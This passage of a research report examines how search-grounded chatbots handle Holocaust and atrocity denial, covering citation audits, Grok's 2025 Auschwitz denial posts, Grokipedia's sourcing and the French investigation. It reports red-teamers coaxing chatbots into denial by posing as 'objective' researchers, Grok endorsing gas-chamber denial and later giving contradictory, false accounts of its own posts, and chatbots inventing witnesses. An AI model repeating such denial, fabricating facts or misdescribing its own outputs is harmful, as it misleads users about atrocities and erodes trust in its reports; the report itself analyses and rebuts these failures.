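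Names cause a similar problem. A Serbian museum's text might call the camp only "Sajmište", and it would then get no score for "Semlin", the most heavily weighted word in either query. Matching by meaning could make up for that if the model knew that both names referred to the same camp, but the more obscure the camp is, the less likely the model is to know this.

Commercial systems use many more signals than these two, including some meant to measure reliability, and the chatbot can reject the top result. A strong model with knowledge of gas vans would probably recognise the denier's argument and reject it. It is less likely to do so if it has almost no knowledge of the camp and the denier's article is the only page that discusses the detail in the question.

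### What chatbots got wrong about massacres in Ukraine

No published test seems to have followed real chatbot queries about obscure camps in this way. The closest evidence comes from *High-Risk Memories?* (April 2026), by Makhortykh and two colleagues. In September 2023, they gave ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 prompts about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Coders compared each of the 666 answers with what Western and Ukrainian experts had established.

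Even the best combinations of chatbot and language were fully accurate only about half the time. The three chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, such as the number of victims in Ukraine or the responsibility of particular groups. Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of these correctly in English.

Answers were usually right about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces and their auxiliaries shot more than 33,000 Jews in two days in September 1941. Accuracy was lower for two less well-known events of that year. One was the pogrom in Lviv, where local people and Ukrainian militiamen attacked and killed Jews with German encouragement. The other was the massacre of Jews in the small town of Liubar.

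This roughly fits the idea that accuracy depends on how much reliable text exists about an event, but there were exceptions. Bing Chat answered only about 20% of the general Holocaust questions correctly in Russian. The chatbots were least accurate on atrocities against Ukrainians, and ChatGPT got none of those questions fully right when asked in Ukrainian. Each prompt ran only once per chatbot and language, so the scores for a single massacre are based on few answers.

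More than half of Bard's answers contained false details, from wrong dates to quotations from invented witnesses. Ukrainian auxiliary police helped the Germans carry out shootings in many places, but Bard claimed in Ukrainian that the Lviv pogrom was the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews. This claim is distortion rather than denial. It may have come from a nationalist website, or Bard may have made it up. The researchers did not record which sources the chatbots cited.

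Makhortykh presented a related audit at a conference in June 2026. *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine* (Bruns, 2026) reports that it used 333 prompts with the same three chatbots and languages, also in September 2023. Only Bard agreed with the experts at least half the time, and only in English and Ukrainian. Bard also added false details to more than half of its answers in every language, while the other two chatbots did so in fewer than 20% of theirs. Some answers were closer to Russian propaganda than to the historical record, and no chatbot mentioned that the Kremlin exploits this history. The two audits probably share much of their data, so the second shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the first.

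All of these levels are out of date, because today's models are far more capable and search the web much more readily. The gap between famous and obscure events may well remain, though smaller, but nobody seems to have repeated the prompts.

The best newer test covers Russian propaganda about the current war rather than atrocity denial. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts that reflected Kremlin-linked claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models by flooding the web. They think such references can come from data voids, where credible outlets have written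 too little about a claim. If that is right, a denial site could turn up in an answer about an obscure camp without anyone having tried to influence chatbots. Only broader studies of which sources chatbots cite could show how often this happens.

### A denial citation, an invented fact and a vague answer

A chatbot can fail in at least three ways when someone asks about Semlin, and only one of them involves a denial source.

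A chatbot could cite a denial site and repeat its false claim that the van was for delousing. Nobody coded the citations in the Ukrainian audits, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. The 2025 propaganda test found chatbots referring to unreliable sites, but not to denial sites.

The chatbot could **invent facts**, such as a moving statement from a survivor who never existed, or borrow details from a better-known massacre. Invented details were common in both audits, particularly in Bard's answers. This can happen when a search finds nothing useful or when the chatbot doesn't search. Deniers can exploit such errors even when they are sympathetic to the victims.

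Or it could give **a vague answer**, saying that conditions at the camp were terrible and many people died. *High-Risk Memories?* reports similar answers from ChatGPT, which was more often partly correct than completely wrong and put the number of Jews shot at Babyn Yar in September 1941 at 30,000 to 60,000. Some prompts got no relevant answer. Even vagueness, which looks like the safest of the three failures, may lead a user who wanted to know about the van to type "Semlin delousing van" into an ordinary search engine and find the denier's article.

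These failures need different remedies. Ranking museums above denial sites could keep the chatbot from citing a denial site, but it wouldn't keep the chatbot from inventing a witness if no museum had written about the camp. To tell the failures apart, an auditor would need to save the answer, the chatbot's rewritten query and the pages it retrieved. If a false detail appears in one of those pages, it probably came from the search; otherwise it came from the model.

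## Audits of the sources that search-grounded chatbots cite

If a chatbot searches the web and gets a camp's history wrong, the error may come from a page it found or from the model itself. The citations are the obvious place to start because anyone can open them. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of chatbot citations on subjects such as health, politics and the war in Ukraine, but nobody seems to have counted how many lead to atrocity-denial sites.

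### How a citation audit works

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. Their method would work for denial with few changes:

1. **Choose the claims.** They took 100 claims from published fact checks, with 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local stories from around the world. They reworded the claims so that a search would be less likely to return the original fact check.
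2. **Vary how the user asks.** They put each claim in six ways, three as a "fact-checker" and three as a "claim believer". A believer might write that certain discoveries have shown the claim to be true, and ask for details that support it.
3. **Collect the citations.** A program typed all 600 prompts into each chatbot's website with web search on, then saved the answers and their links.
4. **Rate each domain.** They used Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 sites, and added categories of their own for government sites, research, social media and disinformation.
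5. **Check each statement against the cited pages.** A language model split every answer into single statements, and a search tool found the five most relevant passages in the cited pages. The model then judged whether those passages supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither.

The last step measures groundedness, the degree to which the cited pages support an answer.

An audit like this covers only the citations that a chatbot displays. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating these citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Perplexity, for example, has a separate page of sources that often lists more than the answer cites, and Vykopal and colleagues left that page out. A denial article could therefore influence an answer without appearing among its citations.

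### A grounded answer can be false

Groundedness and accuracy are easy to confuse. The four statements below are invented examples of what a chatbot might write. The denial article about Semlin is the made-up one from the previous section.

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SS murdered more than 6,000 Jews from Semlin in a gas van. | A museum's history of the camp | Yes | Yes |
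| The Semlin van was for delousing clothes. | A denier's article | Yes | No. The SS used it to murder prisoners. |
| A memorial at Auschwitz once gave a death toll of four million. | A denial encyclopedia | Yes | Yes |
| About 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz. | A museum's opening hours | No | Yes |

The delousing answer would get the top score for groundedness because it matches its source, even though the source's claim is false. The answer about the memorial is accurate, but it directs readers to a denial site. An audit needs to rate the source as well as check the statement against it, and someone still has to check whether the statement is true.

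In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that had citations and could be checked. They also scored the answers against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between that score and how well the cited pages supported the answer. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations (40% of the available points, against 39%).

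Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from memory, or write first and then look for matching citations, but they could not test either explanation. If the same thing happens with history questions, removing a denial site from the citations might leave a false answer unchanged.

Groundedness scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one claim in nine lacked support, a far better result than Agnoli and colleagues found for the same product. They point out that the other study used simpler questions and a different model as the judge.

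### What 28,698 citations showed

The four assistants that Vykopal and colleagues tested produced 28,698 citations, of which 337 (1.2%) led to disinformation sources.

| Assistant | Citations per answer | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Answers with a disinformation source | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
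| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

About 2% of the sources GPT-5 cited were disinformation sources, but it cited about 20 sources per answer, so roughly one answer in seven included at least one. The share of answers is probably more meaningful to a user than the share of sources. It also makes a chatbot that cites many sources look worse than one that cites few, even if the disinformation source is at the bottom of a long list.

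Results were worst on the war in Ukraine, which accounted for 129 of the 337 disinformation citations. About three-quarters of those 129 led to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o took 4.6% of its rated citations on the war from low-credibility sites, compared with 1.3% on health.

Answers that cited low-credibility sources varied in how much they relied on them. Only 1% of Qwen Chat's statements overall rested on such sources, but in the answers that cited at least one, about 60% of the factual statements did. A denial site may do much more damage in a short list of sources than in a list of 20.

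The chatbots probably did better on these claims than they would on topics that fact-checkers haven't covered. Every claim came from a published fact check, so a rebuttal already existed for the search to find, and nearly 90% of the OpenAI models' answers cited at least one fact-checking site. There may be no such page for a question about an obscure camp.

Unrated sites are another problem. The paper describes leaving them out of the percentages, but its formula seems to include them as neither credible nor non-credible. Either way, an unrated denial site would not have raised the low-credibility figure unless the researchers had put it in their disinformation category. The same goes for any new site, such as the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia.

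### When the user assumes the claim is true

A believer's wording had only a small effect. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility citations rose from 1.8% with the fact-checker's prompts to 2.7% with the believer's, and GPT-5's rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. Qwen Chat's share barely changed, and Perplexity's was slightly lower with the believer's prompts. The margins of error overlap for all four assistants. The paper's significance tests for this comparison look like a copying error, because they repeat figures from the comparisons between assistants.

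The true effect may be larger, since one of the three fact-checker prompts also took the claim for granted. It began "Given that" and the claim, then asked the chatbot to explain with evidence. The effect may also be larger because some of the 100 claims were true, such as that Kamala Harris was an original backer of the Green New Deal, and a user who believes a true claim is unlikely to lead the search to bad sources.

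Low-credibility sources made up 0.4% of GPT-5's citations in the 58 conversations where it reasoned at length before answering, and 2.2% in the other 542. This doesn't prove that reasoning helped, because GPT-5 may have reasoned longer on questions with better sources. If it did help, today's models should cite fewer bad sources than GPT-5 did.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that journalists ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In mid-July 2026, they asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the false event had happened. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines. They cited state-aligned media at about the same rate as the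 search engines linked to it.

In one of the failures, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it; the story came from a fake *Le Point* video spread by pro-Russian sites. This would mislead an audit that looks only at a source's reputation. Deniers similarly cite the Red Cross for a death toll that it never compiled.

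### Did any of the topics touch atrocity denial?

One of Vykopal and colleagues' 100 claims was atrocity denial, alleging that Ukraine was staging evidence of Russian atrocities and war crimes. UN investigators have documented killings and torture of civilians by Russian forces, including the killings at Bucha. Another claim portrayed Russia's invasion as protecting people from genocide, which invents an atrocity rather than denying a real one. None of the claims concerned the Holocaust or any other atrocity covered in this report.

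The staging claim appeared in only 24 conversations, six with each assistant. The paper reports results by topic, so it gives no separate figure for those conversations, but anyone could check the public data. Even if none of the 24 answers cited a bad source, the true rate for that claim could be as high as 12%.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites in 33% of answers. It argued that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories so that the models would train on them or find them in searches. Alyukov and colleagues criticised the report for not publishing all its prompts, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with those that repeated it. Their own test of four chatbots, described in the previous section, took place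 in April 2025.

The researchers expected Pravda sites to turn up in answers to all kinds of questions about the war if grooming had worked, but mainly in answers to narrow questions if the cause was data voids. Three of their 13 prompts covered widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and the last five came from NewsGuard. Each chatbot answered every prompt eight times, which gave 416 answers.

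Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from five of the ten narrow prompts, and none from the three general prompts.

This fits the data-void explanation, but the evidence is weaker than a sample of 416 answers would usually provide. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight runs of three prompts and in half the runs of a fourth, and Grok cited it in six runs of another. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. The 34 citations therefore come from only five of the 52 combinations of chatbot and prompt. If each combination is counted as one observation, the rate is about 10%, with a margin of error from 4% to 21%.

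The narrow prompts also concerned subjects that reliable outlets had covered less than those in the general prompts, and their wording was closer to that of Pravda's stories. Wording alone can push one page above another, as the Semlin example showed. Alyukov and colleagues did not count the reliable pages available for each prompt, so they can't separate the effect of wording from that of sparse coverage. They also acknowledge that they could not rule out invented answers or a campaign aimed at particular queries.

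NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that offers some independent support. The paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

For denial, the seeding and data-void explanations partly overlap. According to Alyukov and colleagues, the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin stories in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the same events. Denial publishers are far more selective, and their books on single camps were filling data voids long before chatbots existed.

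If denial follows the same pattern, citations to denial sites should appear mostly in a few products and in answers to narrow questions that borrow deniers' wording. An audit that asked only "Did the Holocaust happen?" would probably find nothing. When ADL asked several chatbots that exact question, none gave obviously incorrect information.

Publishing a rebuttal may not fix such an answer straight away. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after publishing articles on the claims.

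### Citing a denial site in order to rebut it

A program that counts domains can't tell whether an answer relies on a source or refutes it. Alyukov and colleagues read all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and found that the answers presented them very differently:

| How the answer treated the claim or the source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Supported the false claim | 4 |
| Presented the matter as one of "conflicting reports" | 10 |
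| Called the claim unverified | 10 |
| Linked the claim to disinformation outlets or campaigns | 9 |
| Identified Pravda itself as a disinformation outlet | 1 |

A domain count would give a failure rate of 8%, while counting only the answers that supported the false claim gives 1%. For atrocity denial, the "conflicting reports" group should also count as failures, because an answer that treats the existence of the gas chambers as an open question gives deniers much of what they want. That would make the rate 3.4%.

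The opposite error, missing false answers that cite no bad domains, is just as serious. Gemini did worst, giving 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site, so an audit that counted only bad domains would have given it a perfect score.

Domain lists are also unreliable for classifying individual pages. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and decide whether each one supported a particular piece of Russian propaganda. A list of known propaganda sites found only 35% of the supporting pages, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported the propaganda. Many of the pages it missed were on mainstream sites, including a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had backfired on Europe.

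A list of denial publishers would probably flag pages more accurately, because nearly everything those publishers post about the Holocaust promotes denial. The list would still miss denial posted elsewhere, as it would in a corpus audit, and it could not show how an answer had used a page.

Having a language model read the pages is better but not yet reliable. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, the smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it. Even GPT-5.4, the most precise model, was wrong about roughly a quarter of the pages it flagged. When human coders disagreed, they tended to make the same mistake, so historians would need clear instructions for this part of the work.

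Groundedness checks can also miss false claims that a chatbot attributes to others. Vykopal and colleagues excluded statements that only report what others claim, because their judging model often misclassified them. This avoids penalising a chatbot that writes "deniers claim that the van was for delousing", but it could also exempt "some researchers believe that the van was for delousing", which lends the false claim some authority.

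### Tests that asked about the Holocaust

The tests that did cover the Holocaust were much less systematic. In 2026, Conspiracy Watch, a French organisation that monitors conspiracy theories, took part in a two-day World Jewish Congress exercise in New York. More than 45 specialists in antisemitism and online hate tried to get harmful answers from leading chatbots, a practice known as red-teaming.

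When testers posed as an "objective" researcher, some systems argued that the Holocaust did not occur, despite overwhelming evidence that it did. In another case, a chatbot confirmed that Hamas had used sexual violence in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. When the tester changed only the user's stated identity, the chatbot questioned whether there was enough reliable information. A UN team has found reasonable grounds to believe that rape and gang rape took place during the attack.

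The participants also noticed that a few favoured sources could supply much of an answer and skew how it presented the subject. One denial page could therefore strongly influence an answer. But Conspiracy Watch does not report that any of these sources were denial sites, and an argument for denial that a chatbot wrote on request may not have come from a web page.

This exercise can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the testers were looking for failures and Conspiracy Watch doesn't say how many attempts they made. Even a failure that took hundreds of tries would appear in its account. Conspiracy Watch also mentions a proposal to measure what percentage of answers cite conspiracy websites, which is close to the missing audit. The organisers planned to publish full findings later.

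In 2024, soon after Google began putting AI summaries above its search results, The Forward's *Google is answering search queries with AI now* tested both the summaries and Google's chatbot with questions about the Holocaust. The chatbot resisted the journalist's attempts to lead it into denial. It recommended Yad Vashem and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, though usually only their homepages. It also incorrectly named Primo Levi, who was Jewish, as a non-Jewish writer on the Holocaust.

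The search summaries appeared for only two of her queries. One described Auschwitz primarily as "a quarantine camp for Polish political prisoners" and played down its role as a death camp. Auschwitz did open in 1940 as a camp for Polish political prisoners, but around a million of the people who died there were Jews. A reputable page could easily support the summary's description, so a citation audit might have found nothing wrong, because it checks single statements and not what an answer leaves out.

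Google has changed its summaries many times since then, so the example is out of date. But omission is still a problem in other fields. Agnoli and colleagues' health summaries scored 54% for accuracy but only 22% for completeness.

### What rate can the existing studies rule out?

The audits can't rule out any particular rate of citing denial sites in answers about atrocities, because none of them asked enough such questions and recorded the sources. For widely debunked claims on other subjects, they rule out very high rates of citing low-credibility sites. Even GPT-4o's result on the war, the worst in Vykopal and colleagues' study, implies that at most about 6.5% of its rated citations come from such sites. The rate for denial sites on well-known Holocaust questions is probably far lower, since museums and encyclopedias have covered those questions thoroughly. For questions about obscure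 camps, the evidence gives little reason to favour a rate of 0.1% over one of 10%.

Existing methods would make a first count of cited denial sources fairly easy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes an audit that put 712 questions to four AI search tools and ran every cited page through a detector for AI-written text. The detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. An auditor could instead check the cited pages against a list of denial publishers.

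Another option is to search existing collections of citations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analyses more than 366,000 citations from real chatbot conversations. Searching that data for denial domains would help show how often ordinary users encounter them. It would probably reveal little about obscure camps, because few people ask about them.

A targeted audit would need many different questions more than many repetitions of each, since Copilot cited the same network every time it received certain prompts. If an auditor asked a chatbot 300 different questions about lesser-known camps and massacres, once each, and no answer cited a denial site, that would rule out a citation rate above about 1% for questions of that kind. Asking 30 questions ten times each would also produce 300 answers, but if each question always returned the same sources, finding no denial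 sites would rule out only rates above about 10%.

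## Incidents in deployed systems: Grok, Grokipedia and ChatGPT

Nobody has counted how often chatbots cite denial sites, but some chatbots have repeated denial to real users. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a conversation, and its replies appear as public posts. This makes its failures easier to find than those of a chatbot that answers in private, which may partly explain why its record looks so bad.

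### Grok on the Holocaust in 2025

In May 2025 a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* that Grok correctly answered six million, then added that it was "sceptical of these figures" because they might have been "manipulated for political narratives". Historians calculated the figure from German deportation and killing records and from prewar and postwar censuses. Their estimates range from just over five million to about six million.

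xAI said that month that somebody had changed Grok's system instructions without authorisation. These are the operator's directions, which the model receives along with every question. The company was responding to a different embarrassment, in which Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It was a later post by Grok that blamed the same change for the answer about the death toll. The dates fit, so this may well be right.

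The second episode was much worse. On 17 November 2025, in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier, a user asked Grok whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz had originally been disinfection rooms. Grok answered in French that the plans of the crematorium showed facilities "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". It also claimed that the cyanide traces in the walls were too small for repeated gassings, and that laws, one-sided teaching and a taboo kept people from examining the evidence.

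The Auschwitz Memorial, which runs the museum at the camp, publicly corrected the post. The SS built gas chambers at Auschwitz to kill people, separate from the several structurally simple rooms where it used Zyklon B to delouse clothes. The plans of some of the gas chamber buildings show undressing rooms, openings for dropping in the poison, ventilation, lifts for moving corpses and large ovens. The Memorial's spokesman, Paweł Sawicki, also pointed to an SS inventory of 30 July 1943 that lists every disinfection room in the camp complex and doesn't include the gas chambers.

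Grok's claim about cyanide comes from the Leuchter report. Leuchter took thick wall samples, which diluted the surface layer where cyanide collects. The manager of the laboratory that tested the samples later said Leuchter's method had made the results effectively meaningless.

### Four possible causes

Grok may have learned this from denial sites, but there are at least three other possible explanations, and they would require different fixes.

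| Possible cause | How it could have produced the answer | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned Leuchter's argument from denial texts and repeated it | The same answer appears with no thread, no search and neutral instructions |
| Retrieved X posts | Grok searched X, found posts by deniers and summarised them | A log shows those posts, and the answer improves without them |
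| The thread | The model continued in the spirit of the denier's post and the replies below it | The same question gets an accurate answer when someone asks it separately |
| System instructions | xAI told the model to distrust mainstream accounts, or to match the tone of the conversation | The answer improves when researchers replace the instructions |

The content of the answer doesn't settle the matter. Leuchter's argument probably appears in the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web, if only in rebuttals, so its presence there doesn't by itself explain why Grok endorsed it.

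Two later observations count somewhat against training data as the main cause. A day after the French post, Grok answered a German prompt by calling the claim about the crematoria false. By the end of that week, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate, according to The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*. xAI is unlikely to have retrained Grok from scratch in a few days. Either it changed something quicker to change, such as the instructions or an output filter, or the same model's answers vary with the conversation and by chance.

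An earlier incident also points towards the thread and the instructions. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which was hate speech rather than denial. xAI said afterwards that a code change, separate from the underlying language model, had left Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If some of that weakness remained in November, a leading question under a denier's post would be likely to expose it. This is probably the best guess, but xAI hasn't published the records needed to test it.

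xAI could run the test fairly cheaply. It could ask the November question with and without the thread, with and without a search of X, and with the live instructions or neutral ones. That makes eight combinations, and 100 runs of each would produce 800 answers. The company would need to use the model version of 17 November and the posts that existed that day.

The causes might also have little effect unless combined. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 runs of each setup produced no denial answers with everything switched off, one with only the thread, one with only the live instructions, and 20 with both. Neither the thread nor the instructions would then be the cause on its own, and removing either would prevent nearly all the denial answers.

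### Why Grok can't explain itself

Grok's German answer described the claim as an "anomalous glitch" that had "resulted from unfiltered training data" and said that the post had been deleted at once. This explanation is not evidence that denial texts reached the model through training.

A language model has no record of which documents shaped a given sentence. When somebody asks Grok about one of its old posts, the model has at most the text of that post and any search results, and it generates a plausible reply. News articles about chatbot errors often blame unfiltered data, so Grok is likely to produce that phrase whatever the real cause. The statement would be evidence only if Grok were more likely to produce it when the cause was training data than when it was something else, such as the thread, and there is no reason to think so.

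Grok's other replies support this. In one, it denied ever having made the claim. In another, Worldcrunch reports, it responded to a user's challenge by defending the claim as free expression under the US Constitution. Grok's accounts are too inconsistent to be reliable, and it generated them in separate conversations with no memory of the event.

Grok's explanation of the May answer has the same problem, although in that case xAI had at least confirmed that an unauthorised change took place. A detailed statement from engineers would be much stronger evidence, even allowing for the company's interest in the outcome, because they can read logs and earlier versions of the instructions. Outsiders can't check the training explanation with a tool like OLMoTrace because Grok's training corpus is not public.

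### The Paris investigation

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened a case on X in January 2025, after a lawmaker complained of biased algorithms. In November it added Grok's answer about Auschwitz to the case and told reporters it would examine how the AI worked. Denying Nazi crimes is an offence in France, and several ministers reported the posts to the prosecutor. Two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint against Grok and X.

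The case has since grown, mainly because Grok generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* describes a search of X's French offices in February 2026 and a summons to Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither of them attended. The US Department of Justice has reportedly declined to help the French, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*.

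On 7 May 2026 the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The suspected offences include complicity in denying crimes against humanity. Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) that the prosecutor had asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If those named failed to answer a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. In French law, formal investigation comes before any decision to hold a trial, although some English-language reports call it "charges".

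Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, repeated the demand in a book due out on 2 September, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*.

### What Grokipedia cites

On 27 October 2025, three weeks before the French post, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. It began with 885,279 articles. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8% of them within three days and compared them with English Wikipedia articles of the same title.

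They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and measured how similar the passages were in meaning. About 56% of the articles carried a notice saying that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.90. The rest, which included most articles on history and controversial subjects, averaged 0.77.

Triedman and Mantzarlis judged the citations by looking up their web domains in two lists of ratings, one of which Wikipedia's editors maintain.

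| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

About 5.5% of Grokipedia's citations go to sources that Wikipedia's editors reject, nearly twice Wikipedia's share. The editors' list covers only 880 domains, and most citations in both encyclopedias go to sites that neither list rates. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a sister organisation of Wikipedia, but he did this research independently. The dataset is public, so anyone concerned about bias can check the counts.

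Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles never did, a finding that made headlines. Triedman and Mantzarlis's percentages imply that Grokipedia has somewhere over 40 million citations, so about one in a million leads to Stormfront. Grokipedia cited the Unz Review, a webzine that has published Holocaust denial, 227 times, but this got far less attention.

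Both sites publish plenty of material other than denial, so neither number measures denial. The paper has no count for publishers devoted to denial, such as the Institute for Historical Review, but searching the dataset for their domains would take minutes.

### Does citing Stormfront mean endorsing it?

The journalist Poulson objected to the headlines in *In defense of critical citations*. He argues that writers often cite people they despise, because the best evidence of what extremists believe is what they write. In his view, treating such citations as a fault pushes writers towards second-hand sources and makes their claims harder to check. Poulson, who is critical of Musk, found the 42 citations and reprinted the passages around them. They come from 15 articles, nearly all about white supremacist people, groups or portrayals. One citation links to the transcript of an ABC News interview.

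Some of the passages support him. The article on *American History X*, a 1998 film about a neo-Nazi, cites Stormfront six times to show that its users admired the film's most violent scene and wanted to copy the main character's tattoos. Forum posts are reasonable evidence for that. The article on Don Black, Stormfront's founder, cites the forum's own pages for its rules and membership.

The article on *National Vanguard*, a white nationalist publication, is more doubtful. It reports forum users' opinions of the magazine, mostly about feuds within the movement and one leader's conviction for possessing child pornography. But it also describes the publication, apparently in Grok's own words, as "enduring infrastructure for recruitment and education".

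The Don Black article has a much more serious problem. Its section "Historical Revisionism and Related Views" describes Black's forum as questioning the "orthodox narrative" of the Holocaust through "empirical scrutiny", then lists deniers' standard arguments that population statistics show no loss of six million Jews, that cyanide levels in the "alleged gas chambers" were too low, and that the ovens lacked the fuel and capacity. All three are false. Some postwar almanacs reprinted old population estimates, and later figures show that the Jewish population fell by millions. Polish scientists found cyanide in the ruins of the gas chambers, and wartime documents show that the ovens needed about a tenth of the coke per body that Irving assumed.

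The section contains none of this. It leaves the deniers' case unanswered and uses their name for themselves as a neutral label. A defender could call it reporting because it attributes the arguments to Black or his forum, but a reader who had never heard of the Leuchter report would conclude that engineers had raised serious doubts.

Poulson says that where Grokipedia is too soft on its subjects, the fault lies in the writing rather than the sourcing. The Don Black section shows that he is right, but also why this is a weak defence of Grokipedia. Grokipedia could have used the same Stormfront threads to write a good section on how deniers argue. Likewise, a proper article on David Irving has to cite his books, but it would be misleading to leave out Charles Gray's finding that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence.

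A citation count can also miss serious omissions, because an article can leave out important facts even when all its citations are sound. According to The Intercept's *Elon Musk's Anti-Woke Wikipedia Is Calling Hitler "The Führer"*, NBC News noticed that Grokipedia's article on Hitler ran to some 13,000 words before it first mentioned the Holocaust.

### ChatGPT cites Grokipedia

In January 2026 The Guardian found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was using Grokipedia as a source. When its journalists asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers*.

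One of those questions was about Richard Evans, the historian whose report for the London libel trial exposed Irving's misuse of sources. ChatGPT repeated incorrect details about Evans's part in the case that The Guardian had already debunked. Such errors aren't atrocity denial, but a chatbot that gets the expert evidence against Irving wrong weakens one of the best answers to denial.

The other known citations were mostly on narrow subjects, such as Iran's political institutions and a telecoms company's links to the Iranian state. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the journalists asked it to repeat falsehoods about HIV, the attack on the US Capitol or media bias against Donald Trump. A dozen hand-picked questions aren't enough to estimate how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, but the pattern resembles that in the Pravda tests, where bad sources appeared only in answers to narrow questions.

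Other companies' AI products have also cited Grokipedia. The Greek magazine LiFO reports that users had noticed Claude citing it on subjects as harmless as Scottish beer. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*, found citations in several Google products, Perplexity and Microsoft's tools, though Grokipedia was still a minor source overall.

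Grokipedia stopped updating its articles in April 2026 and resumed in September, according to Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. Any error in an article when the pause began would have stayed there all summer, available to any chatbot that searched for the subject.

### How a claim gets past a domain filter

Even if ChatGPT refused to retrieve any page from a list of known denial sites, a claim from one of them could still reach it indirectly. The hypothetical chain below shows how this could happen with the false claim about the gas van at Semlin, in which the SS murdered more than 6,000 Jews.

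| Step | What happens | Is the domain on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A denier's website claims that the van was for delousing clothes | Yes |
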